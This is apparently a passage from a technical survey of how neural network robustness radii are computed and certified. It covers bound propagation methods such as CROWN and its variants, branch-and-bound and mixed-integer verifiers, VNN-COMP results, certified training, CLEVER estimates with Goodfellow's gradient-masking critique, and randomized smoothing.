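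On a clip of a hammer throw, Wu and Kwiatkowska obtained an L2 lower bound of 52.95 after 1,000 iterations and an upper bound of 5,670.31. At the upper bound, the network classified the clip as front crawl swimming with 99.86% confidence. They say that the lower bound covers every possible change, not just those on the grid. But for a single flow of 224×224 numbers, the grid error is 112τ. The lower bound exceeds this only if τ is below 0.47, and the search would then have had to rule out one-step changes to more than 12,000 numbers at once, which would take far more than 1,000 iterations.

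For text, *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) measures distances between word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network. Its tree search replaces one word at the first level, two at the second, and so on. The search takes replacements from the 1,000 or 10,000 nearest words and filters out those that do not fit the grammar. In the sentence "this is art paying homage to art", replacing "art" with "graffiti" changed the predicted sentiment from positive to negative.

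For the lower bound, La Malfa and colleagues replaced A* and the Lipschitz constant with two existing programs, CNN-Cert and POPQORN, which enclose each layer's output between linear bounds. They noted that search-based methods depend on Lipschitz constants that are hard to obtain. On 100 sentences from a collection of reviews, with one common type of embedding, the lower bound for replacing a single word averaged 0.7% of the greatest possible distance, and the upper bound averaged 64.6%. The upper average counts a word as 100% if the search found no replacement that changed the class. Part of the gap arises because the lower bound covers every point in the embedding space, including those that correspond to no word, while the upper bound uses only real words.

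By 2020, members of the group that created DeepGame still used its tree search to find adversarial examples but had turned to bound propagation for proofs. It is unclear how widely anyone has used the game since then.

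## Proving a ball safe by bounding and splitting

A verifier can check a radius by computing limits on what each unit in the network can output anywhere in the ball. It then uses these limits to compute a lower limit on the predicted class's lead over each other class. If all these lower limits are positive, the ball is safe. If not, the verifier can split the problem into cases and bound each case separately. Nearly all the leading verifiers now combine bounding and splitting.

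### Interval bounds

Suppose a network takes any two real numbers, a and b, and has two ReLUs:

p = max(0, a + b) and q = max(0, 2a + b).

Class A's score is 4 + q and class B's is 2p, so A's lead is 4 − 2p + q. At the input (0, 0) the lead is 4. We want to know whether the class can change within an L-infinity distance r, which lets a and b each vary between −r and r.

Interval bound propagation computes the range of each quantity from the ranges in the previous layer. Here a + b lies between −2r and 2r, so p lies between 0 and 2r. 2a + b lies between −3r and 3r, so q lies between 0 and 3r. The lead is smallest if p is 2r and q is 0, which gives 4 − 4r. This is positive for every radius below 1, so intervals certify a radius of 1.

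The MSR is actually 4. The nearest ties are at points such as (0, 4), where p and q are both 4. The interval bound is so much smaller because it treats p and q as unrelated. The output p reaches 2r only when a and b both equal r, and at that point q is 3r, not 0. In a deep network, this kind of error grows from layer to layer. Intervals are fast to compute, though, taking about as long as running the network twice.

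### Linear bounds and CROWN

Linear bounds track how each unit depends on the inputs. If a ReLU's input is positive throughout the ball, its output equals its input, and if its input is negative throughout, its output is zero. Neither case introduces error. Error comes from undecided ReLUs, whose input z can have either sign within the ball.

Suppose z ranges from l, which is negative, to u, which is positive. The graph of the ReLU over this range is a bent line, and the straight line through its two ends lies on or above it:

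max(0, z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

Any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the graph, so max(0, z) ≥ α·z.

In the example, a larger p lowers the lead, so we need the upper line for p, which is (a + b)/2 + r. A larger q raises the lead, so we need a lower line for q, which is α·(2a + b). Substituting both into 4 − 2p + q gives

lead ≥ 4 − 2r − (1 − 2α)·a − (1 − α)·b.

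The right-hand side is linear, and its minimum over the ball is 4 − 2r − (|1 − 2α| + |1 − α|)·r, so the certified radius depends on the slope α.

| Method | Lower bound on the lead | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 − 4r | 1 |
| Linear, α = 0 | 4 − 4r | 1 |
| Linear, α = 1 | 4 − 3r | 1.33 |
| Linear, α = ½ | 4 − 2.5r | 1.6 |
| Exact minimum | 4 − r | 4 (the MSR) |

CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, works this way. It starts from the lead at the output and goes backwards through the layers, replacing each undecided ReLU with its upper or lower line, until only the inputs remain. The lines depend on l and u, so CROWN first finds them by applying the same procedure to each earlier layer. For L1 and L2 balls, it uses the corresponding dual norm to minimize the final linear rule over the ball.

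CROWN sets each slope to 1 if the range of z extends at least as far above zero as below it, and to 0 otherwise. In the example, this gives a slope of 1 and a certified radius of 1.33. α-CROWN instead adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, a step-by-step uphill search, to improve the bounds on the intermediate layers and the final bound together (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the certificate is valid whenever the search stops. In the example, it would find α = ½.

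No other choice of lines certifies more than 1.6 here. At a = −r/2 and b = r, the true value of p is r/2, but its upper line allows 1.25r, and no straight upper bound on p over the same range can be lower. A verifier can do better by adding constraints that involve several units at once. GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, two extensions of CROWN, do this with cutting planes, which are linear inequalities that remove impossible combinations of outputs. Semidefinite programs also capture relations between units, but they take much more computation. *(DNN)²* (Rosen, 2026) adds the requirement that certain products of the variables cannot be negative. Its bounds were consistently tighter than those of the standard semidefinite method and often matched the exact solution.

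### Splitting the undecided units

Splitting removes the error from an undecided ReLU by treating its two cases separately. In the example at r = 3, the best linear bound is 4 − 7.5 = −3.5, which proves nothing.

- If a + b ≤ 0, p is zero. The lead is then 4 + q, which is at least 4.
- If a + b ≥ 0, p equals a + b exactly. With a slope of 1 for q, the lead is at least 4 − 2(a + b) + (2a + b) = 4 − b, which is at least 1.

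Every input belongs to one of these cases, so the radius of 3 is safe. The same argument works for every radius below 4, so a single split raises the certified radius from 1.6 to the MSR.

Splitting q instead shows why β-CROWN is useful. In the case 2a + b ≤ 0, q is zero and the lead is at least 4 − 2r − a − b. Over the whole ball, this bound has a minimum of 4 − 4r at a = b = r, but that point does not satisfy 2a + b ≤ 0. β-CROWN uses the condition by adding β·(2a + b) to the bound, where β is zero or more. The added term is never positive in this case, so the bound remains valid. With β = ½ the bound becomes 4 − 2r − b/2, whose minimum is 4 − 2.5r. β-CROWN optimises β by gradient ascent, as α-CROWN optimises the slopes, so it does not need to solve a separate linear program for every case.

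The case 2a + b ≥ 0 also gives 4 − 2.5r. Splitting q therefore leaves the certified radius at 1.6, while splitting p raises it to 4. In a network with thousands of undecided units, whether the verifier finishes can depend on which units it splits.

Recomputing the ranges after a split can also help. If 2a + b ≤ 0, the upper limit of a + b falls from 2r to r/2. Then p is at most r/2, so the lead in this case is at least 4 − r. In 2025 the developers of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that combines these methods, added Clip-and-Verify, which tightens ranges in this way and discards parts of a case that it has already proved safe. They report that it more than halved both the size of the problem and the running time on networks used to prove that a controller is stable.

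The general procedure is branch and bound. The verifier builds a tree of cases, each of which fixes some ReLUs as on or off. If the bounds prove a case safe, the verifier drops it. If it finds an adversarial example, it stops and reports the ball unsafe. Otherwise it splits the case on another undecided ReLU. Once a case has no undecided ReLUs left, the network is linear there, and a linear program settles the case exactly. The method is therefore complete, but k undecided ReLUs produce up to 2^k cases. For networks with only a few inputs, some verifiers split the ball itself into smaller boxes.

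### Reluplex and mixed-integer programming

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, was an early complete verifier. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and first finds values that satisfy all the linear constraints, even if some outputs do not match their inputs. It then repairs the mismatched ReLUs one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only if repeated repairs fail, so it may never split most of them.

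Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. The checks took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. In the 2025 competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe, three verifiers completed all 186 checks of the same ten safety rules within the limit of 116 seconds per check.

Mixed-integer programming gives the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. For each undecided ReLU with input z and output y, the program includes a switch d that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

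y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·d, y ≤ z − l·(1 − d).

If d is 0, the inequalities force y to be 0 and z to be at most 0. If d is 1, they force y to equal z and z to be at least 0. Solvers start by letting d take any value between 0 and 1. The inequalities then allow every point between the ReLU's graph and its upper line, the same approximation α-CROWN uses. A ReLU whose input cannot change sign in the ball needs no switch, so narrower ranges make the program smaller as well as tighter. For small networks, α,β-CROWN computes the ranges with α-CROWN and then runs a mixed-integer solver.

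This formulation can also find the MSR directly, by making r a variable and solving for the smallest r at which the lead can reach zero. In the example, the MSR is 4. Troxell and colleagues obtained exact radii from a solver in a similar way. Researchers also use exact radii to evaluate attacks.

### NP-completeness

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because we can quickly check a proposed adversarial example by running the network on it. It is as hard as any problem in NP because we can turn 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete logic problem, into a question about a network.

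A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit

max(0, 1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃)

outputs 1 if the clause above is violated and 0 if it is satisfied. Fractional inputs would spoil this, but the network can detect them, because x − max(0, 2x − 1) is zero only when x is 0 or 1. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes all these quantities zero. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

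NP-completeness does not by itself imply that verification takes exponential time. In October 2026, a machine-checked proof from OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes exponential time. Lance Fortnow discusses the proof in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Whether P equals NP is still open.

The theorem covers the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a test with 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas of up to 100 variables. Four verifiers solved all 100.

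### From yes-or-no checks to a radius

Repeated checks can narrow down the MSR by bisection. Each check halves the interval between a safe radius, which can be 0 at the start, and an unsafe one, such as an attack distance. To shrink an interval of width w to a width of δ takes

log₂(w/δ) checks, rounded up.

If the MSR lies between 0 and 1, finding it to within one brightness step (1/255) takes 8 checks, to within 0.001 takes 10, and to within a millionth takes 20. The search can take fewer checks if the verifier finds a counterexample closer to the input than the radius it checked, because the counterexample's distance then becomes the new upper bound.

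The number of checks grows slowly with precision, but the checks near the MSR tend to be the hardest. In the two-ReLU example, the smallest lead within r is 4 − r. At r = 2, a lower bound on the lead can be almost 2 below this minimum and still prove the ball safe. At r = 3.99, the bound must be within 0.01 of the minimum, which usually requires more splitting.

A timeout gives no information about the radius. In the procedure that Elsaleh and colleagues use, a timeout leaves both bounds unchanged, and the next check tries a different radius. Suppose a verifier has certified 0.02 and refuted 0.06, and the check at 0.04 times out. It might still certify 0.03 and refute 0.05. If time then runs out, the MSR is known to lie between 0.03 and 0.05, which is less precise than intended, but both ends are proven. Counting the timeout as "unsafe" would leave the lower bound valid but make 0.04 an unproven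 upper bound. Counting it as "safe" could produce a false certificate.

### Reusing work between checks

The checks in a bisection have a lot in common, but verifiers normally start each one from scratch. Elsaleh and colleagues save what they call conflicts, combinations of on and off ReLUs that the verifier has shown to contain no adversarial example. In the two-ReLU example, "p is off" is a conflict at every radius, because the lead is at least 4 whenever p is off.

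A conflict found at one radius also holds at every smaller radius, since the smaller ball contains no new inputs, but it may not hold at a larger one. In each check, the verifier therefore reuses conflicts only from earlier checks at larger radii. For example, if it fails to certify radius 5 and then checks 3 and 4 in that order, it reuses the conflicts from 5 in both checks, but the check at 4 does not use the conflicts from 3.

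A solver for logic problems stores the conflicts and drops any case that contains one. It can also use them to determine whether a unit is on or off without a split. For example, if "p on and q off" is a conflict and p is already on, then q must be on.

Elsaleh and colleagues added this to Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, and ran the MNIST test described earlier on a network with two hidden layers of 256 units. The average time per digit fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a 1.35-fold speed-up, although more than four fifths of the digits still timed out. The speed-up was larger, at 1.92-fold, on a different task in which the verifier cuts the input region in half whenever it runs out of time. Each half can reuse all the conflicts from the region it came from.

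Verifiers also save time by trying fast methods first and keeping slower ones for the images that need them. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, first runs the network on a fixed number of samples to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes a coarse outer limit on the network's possible outputs, then a finer one, and turns to exact analysis only if both fail.

Graphics processors (GPUs) also make verification much faster. Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so a GPU can bound many branch-and-bound cases at once. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, batches all its operations this way, and the 2026 version of ACT, from the University of New South Wales, also refines its cases in batches. Older complete verifiers usually solve their linear programs on ordinary processors, one case at a time.

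### What verifiers can handle: VNN-COMP

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run them on rented computers of equal cost. Each check consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the limits for one benchmark normally add up to at most six hours. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout earns zero. The best verifier on each benchmark receives 100 points and the others a proportional share, so every benchmark has the same weight.

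If two programs disagree, the one reporting a violation must supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network. They have no comparable check for proofs, but they hope eventually to require proofs that another program can verify.

The table shows the leading programs on the main set of benchmarks. The highest possible score was 1,600 in 2025 and 2,400 in 2026.

| Place | July 2025 | July 2026 |
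|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN (1,567) | α,β-CROWN (2,344) |
| 2 | NeuralSAT (1,430) | Vibecheck (2,279) |
| 3 | PyRAT (1,228) | PyRAT (1,814) |
| 4 | CORA (987) | NeuralSAT (1,726) |
| 5 | NNV (796) | NNV (1,150) |

In 2026 α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main set, or 94%, and Vibecheck, which was new that year, solved 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. It combines known methods, including linear bounds with optimised slopes, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a GPU. Its score came within 3% of that of α,β-CROWN, which a large team had developed over many years, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck.

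Another newcomer, SuperSimple, gives an idea of how much splitting contributes. It runs a standard attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops if none of these settles the check. It found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. SuperSimple competed without a GPU, which may explain part of the gap. But the gap was much larger for proofs than for counterexamples, as we would expect if simple methods can find most adversarial examples but hard proofs require splitting.

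Four of the benchmarks show how verifiers cope with larger image classifiers. These are the 2025 results for α,β-CROWN:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |

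The results in 2026 were almost the same on three of these benchmarks. α,β-CROWN solved 177 of the 200 TinyImageNet checks, all 18 for VGG-16, and 123 of the 200 for the transformers. The images can differ from year to year, so such small changes mean little.

These numbers do not measure certified accuracy, because the benchmarks' designers filtered the images. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they left out images that plain CROWN could certify. For the transformers, they also left out images for which an attack had found an adversarial example. The remaining images are harder than average for a verifier.

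The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its checks allow only one pixel to change, which leaves few ReLUs undecided. The transformers are tiny by current standards, with two or three layers, yet more than a third of their checks remained unsolved, even though each colour value could change by only one brightness step. The products between tokens that prevent standard attention from having a Lipschitz constant are also hard to enclose between linear bounds.

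Two results that look better than α,β-CROWN's should be read with caution. In 2025 NNV reported that 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 balls were safe. When the organisers allowed for rounding differences between computers, 19 of these answers conflicted with counterexamples from other programs. In 2026 ACT reported that all 200 of the transformer balls were safe. Nobody has refuted this, but the benchmark contains few if any unsafe balls, so a program that always answered "safe" would have got the same score.

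### Training networks that are easier to verify

Certified training changes the network so that it is easier to verify. Interval training computes interval bounds for a ball around each image and adjusts the weights to improve the worst scores these bounds allow. Even crude bounds are then fairly accurate for the trained network.

This can happen when more ReLUs become decided within the ball. Suppose training changes p in the example to max(0, a + b − 3). At a radius of 1, a + b − 3 lies between −5 and −1, so p is zero throughout the ball. The interval bound on the lead rises from 0 to 4, which is now the exact minimum, and p no longer needs splitting.

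However, interval bounds are very loose at first, and training against them can reduce ordinary accuracy considerably. MTL-IBP, a 2024 method, uses a weighted average of two training losses, one based on adversarial examples, which underestimates the worst case, and one based on interval bounds, which overestimates it. A small weight on the interval loss preserves more accuracy but makes the network harder to verify.

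Ladner and colleagues report results for six convolutional networks trained this way. For each network, α,β-CROWN checked all 10,000 test images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The "wide" networks have more units in each layer. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset and L-infinity radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5 | 66.0 | 6.6 |
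| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4 | 60.3 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2 | 35.5 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7 | 34.6 | 1.3 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2 | 27.8 | 2.4 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9 | 28.4 | 4.0 |

Certified training leaves few images undecided, even at 8/255. But at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, enough images timed out that we can't tell from these results whether the standard or the wide network is more robust. Although the standard network's certified accuracy is almost 6 points higher, if all the images that timed out were robust, the true robust accuracy would be 72.6% for the standard network and 74.6% for the wide one.

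The timeouts also take up a lot of computing time. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 ran to the 1,000-second limit, which adds up to about 35 days on one machine. Ladner and colleagues consider the long running time of complete verification a major obstacle to further progress in certified training, since a more robust network is of limited use if nobody can prove its robustness in a reasonable time.

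## Radii estimated by random sampling

Verifiers have to analyse a network's internal computation, which limits the networks they can handle. Random sampling only requires running the network, so it works for networks of almost any size. Counting errors among the samples cannot show that an image is safe, because adversarial examples can be too rare for random samples to hit. CLEVER instead uses samples to estimate how fast a network's scores can change near an image, and derives an estimated radius from that. Randomized smoothing uses them to turn the network into a new classifier and to certify a radius for that classifier, with a small, known chance of error.

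### How CLEVER works

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced CLEVER, short for "Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness". It starts from Hein and Andriushchenko's local Lipschitz certificate, which divides a class's lead over a rival by L, an upper bound on the slope of that lead within a distance R. They could bound L only for networks with one hidden layer, but CLEVER estimates it for any network:

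1. Draw 1,024 random points, spread uniformly over the ball of radius R = 5 around the image.
2. Compute the slope of the lead (the size of its gradient) at each point and keep the largest.
3. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and take its upper limit as the estimate of L.
5. Divide the lead by this estimate, and cap the result at R.

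The result is the score for one rival class. The untargeted score is the smallest over all rivals.

Step 4 is needed because the largest slope in a sample is usually below the true maximum. According to extreme value theory, the distribution of suitably rescaled maxima from large samples can approach only three families, and only the reverse Weibull family has an upper limit. For example, suppose the lead is 6, the 500 maxima lie between 9 and 11.5, and the fitted distribution ends at 12. The score is then 6/12 = 0.5, slightly more conservative than the 0.52 that the largest observed slope would give.

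One batch of 1,024 points took 2.9 seconds for MobileNet, a small ImageNet network, and 8.9 seconds for the larger Inception-v3. At these rates, 500 batches take 24 and 74 minutes. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave a score similar to that from 500.

### How the scores compare with attacks

A useful lower bound should be below the attack distance, but not far below it. Weng and colleagues compared their scores with the distances that two attacks found on 11 networks. The table gives untargeted L2 averages for six of these networks. Its attack distances come from Carlini and Wagner's attack, the stronger of the two in L2. Defensive distillation and bounded ReLUs are both meant to make networks more robust. Distillation retrains a network on the confidences of an earlier one, and a bounded ReLU adds an upper limit to the ReLU's output.

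| Convolutional network | Average CLEVER score | Average attack distance |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.72 | 1.50 |
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 0.87 | 1.55 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | 0.83 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.072 | 0.195 |
| CIFAR-10, defensive distillation | 0.130 | 0.285 |
| CIFAR-10, bounded ReLU | 0.045 | 0.159 |

In three of the four comparisons with an ordinary network, the score and the attack distance moved in the same direction. The exception is the bounded ReLU on MNIST, where the score rose but the attack distance fell. Weng and colleagues took the higher score as a sign of greater robustness, but the shorter attack distance suggests the network was less robust.

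Some of the scores are certainly too large. On Inception-v3, the score exceeded the L2 attack distance, and therefore the maximum safe radius (MSR), for 25% of the images when the target was the least likely class, 23% for a random class and 15% for the runner-up. Weng and colleagues point out that the excess was usually small, and on two other ImageNet networks at most 4% of the scores were too large. The scores were much worse on a CIFAR-10 network with a single hidden layer, where the average with the runner-up as target was 0.599, more than twice the average attack distance of 0.262.

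An older method, which estimates L from the slopes between pairs of random points, performed far worse still. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and the runner-up class, it gave an average radius of 2.20, although the attack succeeded at a distance of only 0.19. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the steepest one, so the slope along it is typically only about 1/55 of the maximum. CLEVER avoids this error by computing the full gradient at each point.

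### Why the score is not a certificate

CLEVER's radius is not certified, because its estimate of L can be too small. Weng and colleagues tested whether the reverse Weibull distribution fitted their maxima, and found no significant mismatch for 93% to 100% of the images, depending on the network. But the test covers only the sampled slopes, so a small steep region that every sample misses has no effect on the maxima or the fit.

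The theory also fits ReLU networks imperfectly. Weng and colleagues prove that with one hidden layer, the slope takes only finitely many values, at most one per linear region. The maximum of a large enough sample then equals the largest of these values, and none of the three families describes it. A real network has so many regions that the slopes may look continuous, but then a finite sample misses nearly all the regions.

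A further problem is that almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. For a CIFAR-10 image and R = 5, the chance that a uniformly drawn point is within an L2 distance of 4.9 of the image is 0.98^3072, or about one in 10^27. All 512,000 samples will therefore be almost exactly 5 away. The attacks on the CIFAR-10 networks in the table needed average distances of less than 0.3, so the samples give little information about the slopes in the region that matters most.

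### Goodfellow's objection

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed that CLEVER can give a high robustness estimate for a fragile network. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) defines gradient masking as a condition in which a network's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples, although the examples still exist. By 2018, it was already a known problem for attacks that follow gradients.

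In Goodfellow's example, a staircase function placed in front of an ordinary, fragile network rounds each pixel value up to the next multiple of 1/255. Image files already store such multiples, so the network classifies every image file exactly as before, including adversarial ones. But the staircase is flat between steps, so the gradient is zero at practically every random point. The estimate of L is therefore zero, and the score rises to its cap of 5.

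The staircase has jumps, so it has no Lipschitz constant, and CLEVER is meant only for functions that have one. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which gives the function a very large but finite constant. If the ramps are narrow enough, random points will still miss them. CLEVER's 512,000 samples of a CIFAR-10 image contain about 1.6 billion colour values. If the ramps take up one part in 10^12 of each step, the chance that any of these values lands on a ramp is below 0.2%.

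Goodfellow's second argument is that computers store numbers with limited precision, so every function they compute is either constant or changes in jumps. This is usually harmless, but it can make gradients vanish, for example when a unit with an S-shaped activation function is so far along its flat part that the computer rounds its slope to zero. CLEVER only estimates a bound and cannot detect this problem, so a user who gets a high score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the measurement failed.

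### The reply and later extensions

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the designers of a network can avoid these failures. CLEVER is a tool for people who know how their network processes its input. It uses the network's raw scores, which avoids the rounding that occurs when the network converts them into confidences, and it samples widely enough to reach beyond a small area of masked gradients.

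For the staircase, they used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, a technique that had already defeated several masking defences. The program runs the image through the staircase as usual, but computes the gradient as if the staircase left the image unchanged. This is reasonable because the staircase changes each pixel value only slightly.

They tested this on DenseNet-121, a 121-layer ImageNet network, with two preprocessing steps that mask gradients. One kept only 3 of the 8 bits that store each colour value, and the other applied JPEG compression. The CLEVER scores fell by 19% to 28%, depending on the target class and the preprocessing step, and stayed below the average attack distances for the network without preprocessing. If the masking had made CLEVER overestimate robustness, the scores would have risen sharply.

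The same paper adds a second-order score, which uses the slope at the image and the curvature nearby. Entesari and colleagues later used the same formula for certificates, but here the curvature is estimated from samples. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the second-order score was higher than the original score for 82% of the images when the target was the runner-up class, but for only 24% when it was a random class. A higher score is an improvement only if it is still below the MSR. The experiment could not check this for individual images and only compared averages with an attack.

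Goodfellow was right on the main point, which is that CLEVER does not give a lower bound and its failures can go unnoticed. The reply shows that a designer can correct for a masking layer that is known and leaves the image almost unchanged, but Goodfellow had already allowed for this when he suggested removing the staircase. The correction does not help with masking that nobody has noticed. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* adds that masking is a matter of degree, and that confirming suspected masking usually means designing a new attack for that network. The results for Inception-v3 also show that CLEVER can overestimate the radius of an ordinary network with no defence. The score is reasonable for a rough comparison of similar networks, but not as evidence that a particular image is safe.

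### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing changes the classifier so that sampling can support a proof. It starts from any network, called the base network, and adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the input. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base network gives most often for such noisy copies. Two groups proved in 2018 and 2019 that smoothed classifiers have a certified radius, but their formulas gave smaller radii than necessary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible one. If the base network returns class A for noisy copies of x with a probability of at least p, where p is more than one half, the smoothed classifier returns A everywhere within an L2 distance of

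σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ(1.28) ≈ 0.9, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28.

The proof asks how far the probability of class A can fall when the input moves by a distance d.

1. Give each noisy copy a position z, its distance from x along the direction of the move, in units of σ. Before the move, z follows the standard normal distribution. After the move, it follows the same distribution centred on d/σ.
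2. The move therefore makes copies with a large z more common and copies with a small z rarer. The ratio of the new density to the old one is e^(z·d/σ − d²/(2σ²)), which grows with z.
3. The worst base network for a given p returns A for the copies that become rarer, which are those with z below some cut-off, and another class for all the rest. Class A has probability p before the move, so the cut-off is Φ⁻¹(p).
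4. After the move, the probability of A for this worst network is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). This is more than one half as long as d is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Any other base network with the same p gives A a higher probability after the move, so the radius holds for all of them. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 ≈ 0.64. If the input moves by 0.4, the probability of A can fall no lower than Φ(1.28 − 0.8) ≈ 0.68.

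We can't certify a larger radius if we know only p, because the worst network in step 3 changes class just beyond this one. That network is a linear classifier, and for linear classifiers the formula gives the exact MSR. For example, the point (3, 2) is an L2 distance of 2.4 from the boundary of the rule 3a + 4b − 5. With σ = 2, the noisy copies stay in class A with probability Φ(2.4/2) ≈ 0.885, and the certified radius is 2 × 1.2 = 2.4.

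A second formula also uses the probability q of the runner-up class:

(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

Most researchers assume that the runner-up gets all the remaining probability, so q = 1 − p and the two formulas agree. But *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the second formula can certify a radius even when p is below one half. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.45 and q = 0.2, for instance, it certifies a radius of about 0.18, while the simpler formula certifies none.

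### Estimating the probability from votes

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues' program estimates it from noisy copies of the input. It first classifies 100 copies to guess the top class, then classifies 100,000 new copies and counts how many get that class. The copies have to be new because a class that won the first vote partly by luck would look more common than it is if the same copies were counted again. From the count, a standard statistical formula gives a lower bound on p that is correct with probability at least 1 − α, where α is usually 0.001. If the bound is one half or less, the program abstains.

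If a class has true probability p, all n copies get that class with probability p^n. When they all do, the lower bound on p is therefore the value for which p^n = α. For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this is 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.81, the certified radius for σ = 0.5 is about 1.91. No larger radius can be certified with these values of σ, n and α, even if the base network returns the same class for every input and the true radius is infinite.

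| Copies, all in one class | Certified radius (σ = 0.5, α = 0.001) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.17 |
| 10,000,000 | 2.41 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of copies adds less to the radius than the one before. It reduces the largest plausible share of copies assigned to other classes tenfold, but the tail of the normal distribution is so thin that the corresponding cut-off changes only slightly.

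For most images the votes are not unanimous, and adding copies then increases the certified radius even less. If the classifier assigns 90% of the copies to the top class, the certified radius is about 0.55 with 1,000 copies and about 0.63 with 100,000. It cannot exceed 0.64, the radius for an exact p of 0.9, however many copies are used.

### What the guarantee covers

The certified radius applies only to the smoothed classifier, so anyone who certifies an image by smoothing and then uses the base network alone has no guarantee. Suppose the base network misclassifies a tiny region of inputs at a distance of 0.01 from x. Its MSR at x is then at most 0.01. But hardly any noisy copies of x fall into that region, so p may still be 0.9, and the smoothed classifier keeps its certified radius of 0.64.

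The guarantee can also be wrong, with probability at most α for each image, because the noise is sampled at random. If the program certifies 10,000 images at α = 0.001, we should expect no more than about ten false certificates. In all other cases, the guarantee holds for every change within the radius, including those a skilled attacker would choose.

Each prediction by the smoothed classifier also requires a vote over noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues found that 100 copies were enough for an accuracy of 65% on ImageNet with σ = 0.25. The program abstains if the vote is too close to call, which happened for 12% of the images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. The certificate guarantees that the winning class stays the same within the certified radius, but the true vote can be almost even near the edge, so an attacker may be able to cause more abstentions there.

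### The link to Lipschitz constants

Smoothing gives any network a known Lipschitz constant. Cohen and colleagues cite a result from 2019 that if h(x) is the probability of a class for noisy copies of x, then Φ⁻¹(h(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ in the L2 norm. This constant doesn't depend on the base network's weights or design.

As with other Lipschitz certificates, the radius is the top class's lead divided by the sum of the two scores' Lipschitz constants. If we use Φ⁻¹ of each class's probability as its score, the lead is Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q) and the constants add up to 2/σ, so the radius is (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), as before. More noise makes the scores change more slowly, but it also makes the images harder to recognise, which brings p closer to q.

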